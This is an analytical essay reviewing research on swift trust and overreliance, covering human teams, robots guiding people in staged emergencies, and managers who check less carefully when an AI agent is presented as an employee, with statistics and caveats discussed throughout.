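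Thommes describes the case of Elaine Bromiley, who went into hospital in Britain in 2005 for routine sinus surgery and had trouble breathing soon after the anaesthetic. The doctors could not insert a breathing tube, but kept trying while her oxygen was dangerously low. Nurses brought equipment for a surgical airway and called for an intensive care bed, but the doctors used neither. When the doctors later sent her to the recovery unit, nursing staff doubted the decision but did not know how to raise their concerns. She died 13 days later.

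More suspicion among the nurses would have helped little, because they had already seen that something was wrong and needed a way to make the doctors listen. But the doctors kept to a familiar procedure after the situation had changed, which is the mistake we would expect if early trust reduces checking. The case therefore fits both explanations, and nobody measured how much the staff trusted one another.

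Thommes's recordings don't show which account is right either, because they contain only what people said aloud. The low-trust teams had deeper discussions, which seems to count against the idea that trust makes people speak up. But the experimenter had told these teams that someone had made mistakes, which may have led them to check more and also made it easier to question a teammate without seeming rude.

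To test whether trust replaces checking, helps people speak up, or both, researchers could plant errors in a teammate's work. They would vary what participants hear about the teammate's competence and, independently, how safe it is to object. Participants would privately list the errors they found before any discussion, and the researchers would record which of those errors participants then mentioned to the team. If trust replaces checking, people who think highly of the teammate should list fewer errors. If trust helps people speak up, they should mention more of the errors they listed.

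Both effects could occur at once. Suppose a teammate's work contains 20 errors. Wary members find ten but mention only five, while trusting members find six and mention them all. A researcher who looked only at the team's final result would conclude that trust helped, even though it led members to find fewer errors.

### A prediction for the refund code

People may also check an AI agent's work less when they think they know enough, but none of these studies tested this, since all the teammates were human. The clear description, the passing tests and the colleague's name may convince the developer reviewing the agent's refund code that she knows enough. If so, she would spend less effort comparing the nine files with the company's refund policy. A job title that presents the agent as an employee might have the same effect.

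This should do little harm and save her time if the change is routine, such as new wording on a refund form. If the company is introducing a new type of refund, she will probably miss more errors. The agent also worked alone, much like members of Langfred's high-autonomy teams, so the reviewer has had no chance to notice a mistake while it worked.

She may not realise which kind of change she is reviewing. She learns what the change is about from the same description that raises her trust, and an agent that has misunderstood a new rule may describe its work as a small update. If reviewers behave like the students in the emergency task, they won't automatically check more carefully when something is new.

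The benefits of speaking up would only partly carry over to work with a coding agent. A human author who feels trusted may volunteer a doubt, but an agent can respond to the reviewer's trust only if she shows it in what she writes. Trust between the reviewer and the colleague who started the agent could still help, because she may find it easier to ask whether the colleague has read the files.

To test the prediction, researchers could tell some reviewers, truthfully, that the agent had made mistakes on an earlier task. If the prediction is right, these reviewers should find more errors than other reviewers do in unusual changes, but about as many in routine ones. They might also reject more correct changes, so researchers would have to count both missed errors and wrongly rejected changes.

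## Robots met for the first time in an emergency

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues staged a fire to test whether people would follow an unfamiliar robot out of a building. They found that people can watch a robot make a mistake and still follow it a few minutes later.

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes an experiment with volunteers, mostly college students, who did not know what the study was about. A brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led them to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

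While the volunteer sat in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the volunteer had come in through.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had just seen it perform badly.

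They may have had a good reason to follow the robot, since the smoke was in the hallway they had come through and a different exit would have been attractive whoever pointed to it. A follow-up study is clearer evidence of overreliance. The robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. According to Georgia Tech, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself.

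The earlier mistakes may also have had an effect that the experiment was too small to detect. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot after seeing it get lost, all 13 people in a group would still follow it in about one in eighteen experiments.

The researchers suggested that time pressure made people see the robot as an authority figure. In their earlier studies in virtual environments, people had not followed a robot that had made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* discusses this contrast and suggests that danger may make people trust a robot more, perhaps because they are more willing to hand over responsibility. But the volunteers may have felt safe. If they assumed a university would not let them come to harm, they could have followed the robot out of politeness or curiosity, and we would learn little about what they would do in a real fire.

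Wagner (2021), a member of the team that staged the fire, warns in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* against assuming that laboratory results will hold in a real emergency, when people are tense and may react to a robot without considering how well it performs. He knew of only one evacuation experiment outside his own group's work that used a physical robot and human participants. About 12 per cent of the evacuees in that experiment followed the robot's guidance. The 100 per cent figure therefore probably depends a good deal on the setting, such as whether there are other people to follow. It is also ten years old, and people who have since used AI at work may react differently.

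The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers' conclusion that such robots must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". The researchers' own experiment casts some doubt on the second option, because an experimenter told several volunteers that the robot had broken down and people still followed it. A warning may have to come as people decide whether to follow.

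### Two rovers and a lost connection

In a Bristol experiment, a three-minute fault had the opposite effect and made some people doubt the robots' motives, although the robots had no motives. Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024), in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, recruited 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter for the experiment, which took place in a former department store. Fifteen of the 22 had no experience with robots. Participants imagined they were firefighters checking a building for gas leaks after a fire. Each worked with two small wheeled robots, identical except that one had a red flag and the other a blue one.

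The participants searched for ten QR codes that represented gas pipework and scanned them with a tablet. Five codes marked safe pipes and earned one point each. The other five marked damaged pipes and were worth five points each, but only if the participant called a robot and waited while it scanned a second code near the floor. Between calls, the robots toured the edge of the room in opposite directions. Two staff members drove them by remote control, and no participant voiced suspicion of this.

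For half the participants, the robots stopped answering calls after three minutes. The tablet first showed "Possible communications problem", then "Robot is unavailable" whenever a participant called. Three minutes later, it showed a message that communications were back, and the robots responded again.

The table shows averages per participant. The trust scores come from *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues, 2024), a second analysis of the same experiment.

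| | No interruption | Three-minute interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after the task (0–100%) | 81.1% | 60.5% |
| Messages sent to the two robots | 12.4 | 35.4 |
| Codes scanned alone | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Codes scanned with a robot | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Time taken | 6 min 15 s | 8 min 28 s |

After the task, trust was significantly lower among people who had lost contact than in the other group. Trust among those who lost contact fell from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent, but with only 11 people in that group, the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.22). Trust rose in the other group, which accounts for part of the gap.

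The number of messages almost tripled, partly because people kept calling robots that didn't answer. But the two groups completed about the same number of joint tasks, because most people who lost contact returned to these tasks later. Lower trust did not noticeably reduce people's reliance on the robots, but nobody could earn the five points alone, so we can't tell whether they would have avoided the robots if they could.

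In interviews, some participants called the robots rude or selfish. One felt that a human's request should come before whatever the robots were doing, while others thought the robots had something more important to do. Another participant suspected a signal problem at first, but began to wonder about the robots' integrity after three or four failed calls. Ratings of whether the robots had integrity and acted as part of the team also worsened compared with the group that had no interruption.

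The participants who thought the robot was selfish were wrong, and the tablet had displayed the correct explanation at the start. The message "Robot is unavailable" may have sounded like a choice. But a loss of contact is evidence about a robot's ability, though not about its integrity. One participant returned only to "half trust" because the robot might "suddenly cut out for a large period of time", a risk that a firefighter would be right to consider.

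Hidden drivers controlled the robots in both experiments, which limits what we can learn from them about autonomous machines. Using drivers let the researchers give every participant much the same failure, but a robot that navigates by itself also makes mistakes nobody has planned. For example, it might stop answering one person's calls but keep answering another's, which would be harder to blame on a bad connection.

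### What people judged the robots by

Haring, Phillips and colleagues adapted the theory of swift trust to robots in *Applying the swift trust model to human-robot teaming* (2021). Their version has four components, each with some counterpart in the two experiments.

| Component | What it covers | Possible examples from the two experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The setting and its pressures | Smoke and an alarm in one, an imagined gas leak in the other |
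| Imported information | What people already know or have heard | Confidence in the university and its engineers |
| Individual tendency to trust | How readily someone trusts in general | Different reactions to the same silent robots, though Milivojevic and colleagues did not measure this tendency |
| Surface cues | What people can see at once | The "Emergency Guide Robot" sign, the rovers' toy-like size and their speed |

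The imported information in Bristol was mostly about people. One participant reasoned that the university would not have brought anyone in if the machine might fail, and told the researchers, "You must have had faith in that machine". Another trusted the engineers because they had presumably put a lot of thought into the robots. Milivojevic and colleagues connect such remarks with a theory in which the "deployer", the person or organisation that puts a robot to use, is a separate influence on trust.

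This borrowed trust is reasonable when the deployer has tested the machine and wants what the user wants. The university had planned a failure for half the participants to see how they would react. The university probably deserved their trust on safety, but they had no reason to infer that the robots would keep working.

The developer reviewing the refund code may likewise trust the agent because she assumes her employer would not let an untested one change the code that calculates payments. If someone at the company has tried the agent on similar changes, she has some evidence for trusting it. But if the company bought a general coding tool and expects reviewers to catch its mistakes, she and the company are each relying on the other to check the agent.

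Surface cues led people to different conclusions about the same machines. One participant dismissed the rovers as toys, while another thought they looked like well-made little Mars rovers. Several thought one robot was much slower than the other, although the two had identical hardware and moved at about the same speed.

Participants also came to prefer the blue robot, largely because of where they stood during the briefing. The experimenters had demonstrated the task at two codes in the anticlockwise direction, so most people started the search that way, and the blue robot happened to be going the same way. In the interviews, 14 of the 22 said they had chosen a robot mainly because it was close. One of them said the blue robot's closeness made it "part of the team", and another thought the red one had gone off on a mission of its own. Similarly, in a virtual evacuation that Wagner describes,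 a robot that accompanied people to the exit persuaded more of them to follow than robots that stood along the route and pointed.

*Advancing Human-Robot Teams* (2022) builds on the account of Haring and colleagues to predict that swift trust will be high when surface cues are familiar and imported information is positive, low when both are unfavourable, and medium when they conflict. The evacuation robot had a reassuring sign, but it had performed badly for half the volunteers a few minutes earlier. If that performance counts as imported information, the prediction for those volunteers would be medium trust, yet everyone followed the robot. This doesn't refute the prediction, because medium trust may be enough to follow a robot when the alternative is a smoke-filled hallway.

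### Trust that is good enough for the task

*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes keeping trust at a level that is good enough for the task at hand, an approach called satisficing. The level required depends on the situation. A slow rover mapping an empty building needs little trust, while an unreliable drone flying near civilians needs a lot. Research on trust after a failure usually focuses on how to restore it.

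Suppose we could measure trust on a scale from 0 to 100, and a firefighter's trust in a robot stands at 60. If mapping the building requires 40, nobody has to do anything. If the next task requires 80, the robot can try to raise the firefighter's trust, for example by explaining what it is doing, or the firefighter can take over some control so that the task requires less trust in the robot. If the robot is likely to fail at the task, trust of 60 may already be too high, and a warning should lower it.

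To do this during a mission, a robot or a command centre would have to estimate trust continually and compare it with what the task requires. Questionnaires would interrupt people during an emergency, so the proposal relies on signs such as how often people give the robot tasks, override it or move away from it. Brain and heart measurements might also help, but a newly formed team is unlikely to have the sensors. It will also have little time to agree in advance on when a human should take control, so the proposal recommends standard arrangements for whole fields such as the emergency services.

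The Bristol experiment offered one candidate for such a sign. Webb and colleagues measured whether participants and robots moved at similar speeds when within two metres of each other. Among people who had lost contact, those whose movements became less synchronised with the blue robot's also lost more trust (r = −0.65, p = 0.04). The correlation was not significant for the red robot, or for either robot in the other group. This is weak support for using synchrony to gauge trust, because only one of the four correlations was significant, and only narrowly, and each group had tracking data for just ten people. People may also have needed time to match a robot's speed again after three minutes without it, regardless of how much they trusted it.

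The level of trust required is just as hard to establish. The Bristol participants who had lost contact reported trust of about 60 per cent and still completed the joint tasks. That was apparently enough for a mock inspection with no danger, but it might not be in a real fire.

The staged evacuation shows why a minimum level of trust is not enough. People trusted the robot enough to cooperate with it, and some cooperated even when it pointed to a dark room. The proposal allows for warnings in such cases, but a robot that has mistaken a storeroom for an exit will not issue one, so someone or something else has to recognise that a warning is needed.

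### Raising trust with explanations and attention

Researchers have tested parts of this proposal, but not the whole cycle of measuring and adjusting trust. The closest test of an explanation during a mission appeared shortly before the proposal. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the player called the robot to help with a fire, but it didn't come because it was helping someone else out of the building, which the player couldn't see. Half the players received the message "I'm busy", and the other half were told that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. In both versions, the robot came back to help after 30 seconds.

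Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 during the game. Trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 after the curt message and from 7.95 to 4.74 after the explanation, so explaining did little to limit the initial drop. By the end, trust had recovered to 7.89 among players who received the explanation but only 6.21 among the others, a significant difference.

The longer questionnaire that players filled in before and after the game gives weaker evidence that the explanation helped. On a scale of 0 to 100, trust fell by 6.35 points with the curt message and 5.79 with the explanation. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the reason itself, since the curt message, "I'm busy", is rude as well as uninformative.

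Players' attitudes to robots had no clear link with their trust before the game, but players with more negative personal attitudes trusted the robot less afterwards (r = −0.38). Robert and colleagues found roughly the reverse with fictional students, where general disposition affected trust until participants had seen some behaviour. Perhaps people rely on their attitudes when they have to interpret a refusal. But the two studies measured different attitudes, and 38 players are too few to settle the question.

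The explanation in the game was true, but players could not check it, so a false one would presumably have restored their trust just as well. The players also had to use the robot for some fires, so the ratings do not show whether an explanation makes people rely on a robot when they should.

Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) did measure reliance in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, and their results show a danger in raising trust. Eighty students in Israel took turns with a robot dog to search for cubes that would help them decipher a code. A hidden operator made the dog either good or bad at searching. The dog also either followed the student around and did a "happy dance" when they found a useful cube, or stayed away and ignored them.

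Next, the students solved nine visual puzzles. The dog walked to its recommended answer for each puzzle before the student chose, and five of its recommendations were wrong. Students whose dog had searched badly and ignored them were the least likely to follow its wrong answers. Those whose dog had searched badly but paid attention to them followed its wrong answers about as often as students whose dog had searched well. The researchers had told everyone that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes.

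So attentive behaviour made up for a poor record, even though it did not affect whether the dog could solve a puzzle. Some students explained that the dog's mistakes made it seem like them. Manor and colleagues see attentive behaviour as a way to preserve trust while a robot is learning, for example in a warehouse. But the students would have done better to trust both dogs' recommendations less, and to the same degree. The 2026 proposal's possible ways to rebuild trust include closeness and synchronised movement, which could also make people more willing to follow a robot that is wrong.

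People may not treat a robot on a screen, as in the game with the burning building, the way they would treat a physical one. Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*. Their 28 participants had to protect computer servers in two campus buildings from intruders and overheating, with the help of patrolling robots that sent alerts to a phone. Half walked through the real buildings, and half played in a detailed virtual copy where they moved at their own measured walking speed.

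Workload differed significantly between the two versions. Participants' comments during the task and in interviews suggested that their strategies, their ideas of how the robots worked and the type of trust they had in the robots differed too. With 14 people in each version, these differences are tentative, but they are a good reason to repeat the test of explanations with a physical robot that people are free to ignore.

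## An AI agent presented as an employee

Some companies now give an AI agent a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether managers check an agent's work differently when they think of it as an employee. On average they did not, but managers whose companies already had AI agents on their charts found fewer errors in documents when they believed an AI employee had written them.

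Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources (HR). Of these, 23 per cent said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation chart, and 31 per cent said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate.

Wiles and colleagues describe an invented AI agent, Heath Ledger, in a finance department. It has a job description and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders and asks for missing documents without human involvement, but a human manager must approve the payments. The same software could do all this without a name or a title. The title is a category cue, like the occupations and group labels that lead people to trust human strangers.

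### Identical documents from three authors

The experiment took place in January 2026, shortly after the survey. Of the 857 managers who returned for it, 813 passed a simple attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors, which were job descriptions for HR managers and budget documents for finance managers. Everyone in a field received the same documents, but the introduction named one of three authors:

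- **An AI tool (261 managers).** The manager had recently started using a generative AI tool and had drafted the documents with it.
- **An AI employee (274 managers).** ALEX-3 had drafted them. It had joined the manager's team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's chart.
- **A human employee (278 managers).** Alex had drafted them. Alex had also joined six months earlier, reported to the manager and appeared on the chart.

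The main measure of how well managers checked for errors was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged passages that contain errors, and recall is the share of planted errors that the manager found. The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager flags ten passages, seven of them correctly. Her precision is 0.70, her recall is 0.35 and her F1 score is 0.47. She could raise her recall to 1 by flagging every line, but her precision would fall sharply. The errors she misses correspond to overreliance, because she has accepted them as correct. Scores are available for the 713 managers who submitted a review.

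Managers then chose whether to ask someone else to review the documents as well. *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an MIT article by Krass, reports that 98 per cent of the comparison group said yes when the request carried no penalty. So the researchers asked again with reward tickets at stake. Managers who requested a further review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who declined kept what they had. Under these terms, only 45 per cent requested a review.

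Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents, mainly among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organisation's leadership.

### No average effect, but a difference in some firms

Across all 813 managers, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool had no significant effect on any main outcome. The average F1 score was 0.48 when the AI was called a tool and differed by only 0.003 when it was called an employee. The uncertainty around that difference makes an average fall of more than about 0.04 unlikely. Requests for the paid review rose by two percentage points, which could easily be chance.

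The results were different among managers whose firms already listed AI agents on a chart.

| Outcome in firms with AI agents on a chart | With "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | Approximate 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | −7 points | −13 to just below 0 |
| Requested the paid review | 50% | +22 points | +8 to +36 |
| Responsibility placed on oneself | 51% | −9 points | −18 to −1 |
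| Responsibility placed on the AI system | 19% | +8 points | +2 to +15 |

Wiles and colleagues show 90 per cent intervals in their charts but don't print the numbers, so the intervals here are rough calculations from their standard errors. They also don't state how many of the 813 managers were in this subgroup. If the share was 23 per cent, as in the survey, the subgroup had about 190 people, or just over 60 for each supposed author. The effect on F1 could therefore be negligible or twice as large as the estimate.

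These figures come from a March 2026 draft that Wiles and colleagues marked as preliminary. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a July version with a new subtitle, "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight". Both versions report a 16 per cent fall in error detection (the 0.069 drop in F1 divided by 0.44).

Two notices from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), whose research institute took part in the study, give the figure as 18 per cent rather than 16. They are *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, about a Harvard Business Review article by four BCG staff, and *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026). Neither explains the difference. BCG is probably reporting recall, the share of errors found, while the 16 per cent refers to F1. But recall fell by 0.071 from 0.37, or 19 per cent, so BCG may also have used a slightly different analysis.

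More seriously, both notices present the 18 per cent as a result for managers in general. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) likewise reports that managers found fewer errors in the AI employee's work, without limiting this to firms with agents on their charts. It adds that the managers given an AI employee became more worried about losing their jobs. In the March draft, the experiment had no effect on such worries, though they were more common in firms whose leaders describe AI as a teammate.

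### How reliable is the subgroup result?

Wiles and colleagues assigned the supposed author at random, so comparing authors within the subgroup is fair. But they could not randomise which companies put agents on their organisation charts, so something else about these companies or their managers may explain why the title mattered there. For example, managers at these companies were more likely than the others to work for a firm with more than 10,000 employees (31 against 17 per cent) and to have a boss who encouraged them to use AI (71 against 53 per cent).

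The researchers checked whether daily AI use, company size or working in the technology industry could explain the result, and none produced the same pattern. They did not run this check for seniority, although 43 per cent of respondents in firms with agents on the chart were managers below director level, compared with 30 per cent elsewhere. Junior managers may be more willing to treat a new "colleague" as somebody else's responsibility.

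Bedard (2026) preregistered the experiment in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*. The public entry lists the outcomes but does not mention organisation charts, and the full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't check whether the team planned this comparison. But managers answered the question about charts before the experiment, so the AI's title cannot have influenced their answers.

The draft compares the title's effect in the two kinds of firm on 24 outcomes. Four differences are significant at the 5 per cent level, when about one would be expected by chance. The four are not all independent, because F1 is calculated partly from recall. The difference in paid requests is the strongest (p = 0.004), while those in responsibility fall just short of significance. The result is worth repeating in a larger sample, but it is weak support for a general rule about AI employees.

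The introductions also differed in more than the title. The tool was new and the manager had used it personally, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and had done the drafting. Managers may check their own work more carefully whether or not the software has a name.

Comparing ALEX-3 with the human Alex helps separate these explanations, because both had six months of service, the same boss and a place on the same chart. In the subgroup, managers who reviewed the human Alex's work scored about five points higher on F1 than those who reviewed the tool's, and requested the paid review 14 points less often. Either difference could be chance, but both go in the opposite direction from the differences between ALEX-3 and the tool. Delegation and length of service therefore can't easily explain the ALEX-3 result on their own.

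### Did managers trust ALEX-3 more?

Swift trust is one possible explanation. According to HCAMag, managers tend to assume that their organisation would not have given them a bad AI employee. The participants in Bristol made a similar assumption about the university that supplied their robots.

However, more of the managers requested the paid review, and they were no more confident about signing off the documents. Managers who thought highly of ALEX-3's work should have expected few errors, believed they had found most of them, and so declined the review.

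The managers were probably reading less carefully. They missed more errors, and their precision, the share of flagged passages that contained an error, fell by about eight points from 0.70, although this estimate is uncertain. If trust had only made them more reluctant to call something an error, their precision should have risen, because they would have flagged fewer passages and most of those would have contained obvious errors.

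This pattern fits better with diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible, and do less, when someone else shares the responsibility. Wiles told HCAMag that managers don't necessarily think the agent's work is so good, but feel that "it's already not my job". This would explain why they checked less carefully, placed less responsibility on themselves and wanted someone else to look.

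It is uncertain whether a weaker sense of responsibility caused the poorer checking. Managers divided responsibility after their review, so some may have realised they had checked badly and then looked for someone else to blame. The researchers also did not report how much managers trusted ALEX-3 or how long they spent on each document. A manager might have trusted ALEX-3 enough to skim its work, then requested a second review because she knew she had skimmed. Thommes's emergency teams give some reason to take this possibility seriously, since those who heard good things about their teammates discussed their information less deeply.

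The paid requests are also weaker evidence of shifting responsibility than they seem. No real colleague had to do extra work, and the ticket rule made the choice a bet on the manager's own performance. Managers in the subgroup found only 37 per cent of the errors on average even when the author was a tool, so a request was probably the winning choice for most of them. Managers' choices matched their performance about 17 points better with ALEX-3. But most people who requested more reviews would have won more tickets, whether or not they sensed how badly they had done.

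Checking less can be rational when checking takes effort. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of workers who can do a task themselves, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and check the result. The best choice for the worker may not be best for the institution.

Suppose another ten minutes of reading costs a manager $23 worth of her time and has a 5 per cent chance of catching an error that would cost the company $1,000. The reading saves the company $50 on average, so it is worth doing. If she expects to bear 51 per cent of the consequences, the reading is worth $25.50 to her, and she continues. If she expects to bear 42 per cent, it is worth only $21, and she stops. Her trust in the agent is the same in both cases. Managers in the subgroup took 51 per cent of the responsibility for the tool's work and 42 per cent for ALEX-3's, but nobody knows whether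 they expected to bear the consequences in the same proportions.

### What a second reviewer can repair

More requests for review could make up for poorer checking. With the tool, managers found 37 per cent of the errors, and half of them asked for a second review. With ALEX-3, managers found 30 per cent of the errors, and 72 per cent of them asked for a second review. If a second reviewer found 37 per cent of the errors that the first one missed, the company would catch about 49 per cent in total in either case.

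The company would have paid for 44 per cent more second reviews and got the same result as before. Kropp, a BCG partner and one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that passing on responsibility in this way creates "excess overhead". The calculation also overstates how much the second reviewer would find, since errors that one person overlooks are often hard for others to see. If the second reviewer also knows that ALEX-3 wrote the document, and finds only 30 per cent of the remaining errors, the total share of errors found drops to about 45 per cent.

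### Responsibility that nobody can enforce

In firms with AI agents on the organisation chart, managers assigned the AI system about 27 per cent of the responsibility for ALEX-3's documents. But ALEX-3 can't lose a bonus or a promotion, and nobody can sue it. Wiles and colleagues call this gap between who seems responsible and who can be held accountable an "accountability wedge". One manager told them that "it's not like we're going to penalize the AI", but also that a mistake is "on the technology", not the human.

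The gap does not depend on a job title, because even when the AI was only a tool, managers in these firms placed 19 per cent of the responsibility on it, compared with 12 per cent among managers elsewhere. A name may still encourage people to hold an agent responsible. Krass describes a company with an agent called Kevin, where people respond to an error by asking, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" That question can be useful if it leads someone to correct Kevin's instructions, but it does harm if nobody asks who approved the work.

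The 27 per cent may exaggerate how much responsibility managers placed on the software, which can't bear it. The researchers asked whom they held accountable for the documents, and a manager could reasonably read this as a question about who had caused the errors. Other managers may have been thinking of the company that sold the system, which a customer can sometimes hold to a contract.

*From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes a related problem, in which authority moves to an AI system while workers remain accountable for the outcome. For example, a supervisor may have to answer for a work schedule that software has fixed. ALEX-3's manager, by contrast, can still reject a draft. But if she approves it without reading it carefully, the agent has in effect made the decision, and her employer can still hold her accountable for it. This is why Wiles and colleagues recommend a named human owner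 for every agent.

People can hold a human more responsible for a mistake when the human works with an AI, instead of shifting responsibility to the machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. Participants placed 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, on a human whose teammate was an AI than on one whose teammate was human. They did so even when they had to imagine being that human.

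Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. Participants saw the AI as working within limits that others had set, so the human seemed to be the one with a real choice. A job title and a place on the organization chart might weaken this effect by making an agent look more independent.

The results for ALEX-3 are compatible with this idea. In firms without agents on the chart, managers took about four points more responsibility for ALEX-3's work than for human Alex's, which matches the direction of the bank studies but could be chance. In firms with agents on the chart, they took about six points less. Wiles and colleagues did not measure how independent ALEX-3 seemed, so a test of this explanation would need to measure that.

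### Supervisors who distrust work done with AI

In six studies published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026, Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker found that participants trusted people less if they worked with AI. We might have expected the opposite if presenting AI as a colleague made managers trust its work. Blizovsky (2026) reports that five of the studies were economic games in which participants' decisions about whether to trust another person affected how much real money they earned. The first two had 392 and 601 participants. The sixth was a field study of academic supervisors who assessed real work by their graduate students.

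*Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an experiment in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They knew whether the employee had used AI but did not judge the report's quality. They trusted 68 per cent of the employees who had worked without AI and 24 per cent of those who had used it. Schilke, who studies trust at the University of Arizona, also reports that people who reveal their use of AI are trusted less, based on 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants.

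These findings don't contradict the experiment with ALEX-3, because the supervisors were judging a person. An employee who uses AI may seem to have taken a shortcut or to lack the skill to do the work alone, but nobody would think less of ALEX-3 for using AI. The supervisors also couldn't check the report's contents, so their choices show whether they would rely on it unread. Wiles and colleagues instead measured how well managers checked what they could read.

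A manager can also distrust an AI agent and still check its work badly. If she thinks its mistakes are someone else's responsibility, she has little reason to look for them, and her distrust doesn't protect the company.

The employer's attitude mattered in both lines of research. Supervisors trusted employees less for using AI, even when the rules allowed it. Dolan (2026), in *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job*, reports that this changed only where company policy explicitly encouraged AI. According to Blizovsky, the loss of trust there was no longer statistically significant, though it may not have disappeared. In the ALEX-3 experiment, the agent's title made a difference only where the employer had already put agents on the organization chart. Official approval may therefore reduce suspicion of AI in the same firms where managers feel less need to check it. No study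 has yet measured both effects in the same firms.

### A job title can outlast the agent

ALEX-3 had supposedly been on the team for six months, so it was not a short-lived agent. But the managers had never seen its work before the experiment and knew only its name, its title and a claim about its past. They may have treated the six months as a substitute for a track record, since staying that long implies that nobody had found a reason to remove it.

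With real agents, such a claim can mislead. Heath Ledger could stay on the finance team's chart for years while a new session handles each invoice and the company replaces the underlying model every few months. A manager who reads "six months on the team" may credit today's model with an earlier model's work. The developer reviewing the refund code knows that her agent's session began twelve minutes ago, but if her company listed the agent as a junior developer called Riley, she might see that session as part of a longer career.

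Researchers could test this by keeping ALEX-3's title and place on the chart but telling some managers that it had started that morning and would be gone after the task. If managers check less because the title makes the work seem like someone else's responsibility, they should miss about as many errors as they do with the six-month version. If they rely on its apparent record, they should check the new agent more carefully.

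## What an agent's first outputs do to later reliance

A reviewer who knows nothing about an agent's past starts to judge it by its first few outputs. She may give these outputs too much weight, since first impressions of people can last. Most experiments have studied how people weigh early outputs. But even if she weighs them fairly, they may be a poor sample of the agent's later work. Simple arithmetic shows how misleading a small sample can be, and this is probably the bigger problem for short-lived agents.

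### Errors first or errors last

The older experiments used simulated systems so researchers could control exactly when errors appeared. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, had people review 40 photographs of insects and similar animals that a computer had supposedly labelled. Some participants saw all 19 correct labels first, while others saw all 21 wrong ones first. About half of the 111 people in the analysis had taken at least a year of university courses on insects.

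Whether the system's right or wrong labels came first made no clear difference to novices, who trusted the system throughout, overestimated its accuracy and often couldn't tell which labels were wrong. Among people who knew insects, those who saw the right labels first reported more trust on average, though their trust fell once the errors began. Those who saw the errors first had low trust at the start, and it rose only slightly. Of these 27 people, 11 wrote that they did not trust the system at all.

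Average trust over the whole session exaggerates the effect of order, because someone who has seen 15 right labels and no wrong ones has good reason to trust the system more than someone who has seen 15 wrong ones. It is fairer to compare participants at the end, when everyone has seen the same 40 images. Knowledgeable participants still estimated the system's accuracy to be higher if the right labels had come first. But order had no significant effect on a longer trust questionnaire (p = 0.055), and nobody had to act on a label.

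Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, measured reliance in three sessions over a week. Their 201 participants searched a website for the one home out of twelve that met a client's requirements, and earned a small bonus for finding it. They could ask an AI system for a suggestion. Within a session, its suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, and the researchers tested all eight possible sequences of correct and wrong sessions.

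People whose only good session came first reported more trust on average than people whose only good session came last (p = 0.013). This comparison is flawed because the average includes ratings from the first two sessions, when the good-first group had seen a better record. When two of the three sessions were good, order made no significant difference.

The table shows what four of the eight groups did in the third session, which had two searches.

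| Advice in sessions 1 and 2 | Advice in session 3 | Asked for a suggestion | Submitted it after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | Right | 69–73% | 84–89% |
| Wrong, wrong | Right | 63% | 67–73% |
| Right, right | Wrong | 72–76% | 11% |
| Wrong, wrong | Wrong | 29–33% | 13–14% |

Once people had seen a suggestion, its quality mattered far more than the system's record. They could compare the home with the client's requirements, so they didn't have to rely on past sessions. A bad record might still have stopped people from asking for a suggestion, but the groups, with only 24 people each, were too small to tell. The two groups that had received only wrong advice had identical histories when the third session began, yet 63 per cent of one and 33 per cent of the other asked for a suggestion in the first search.

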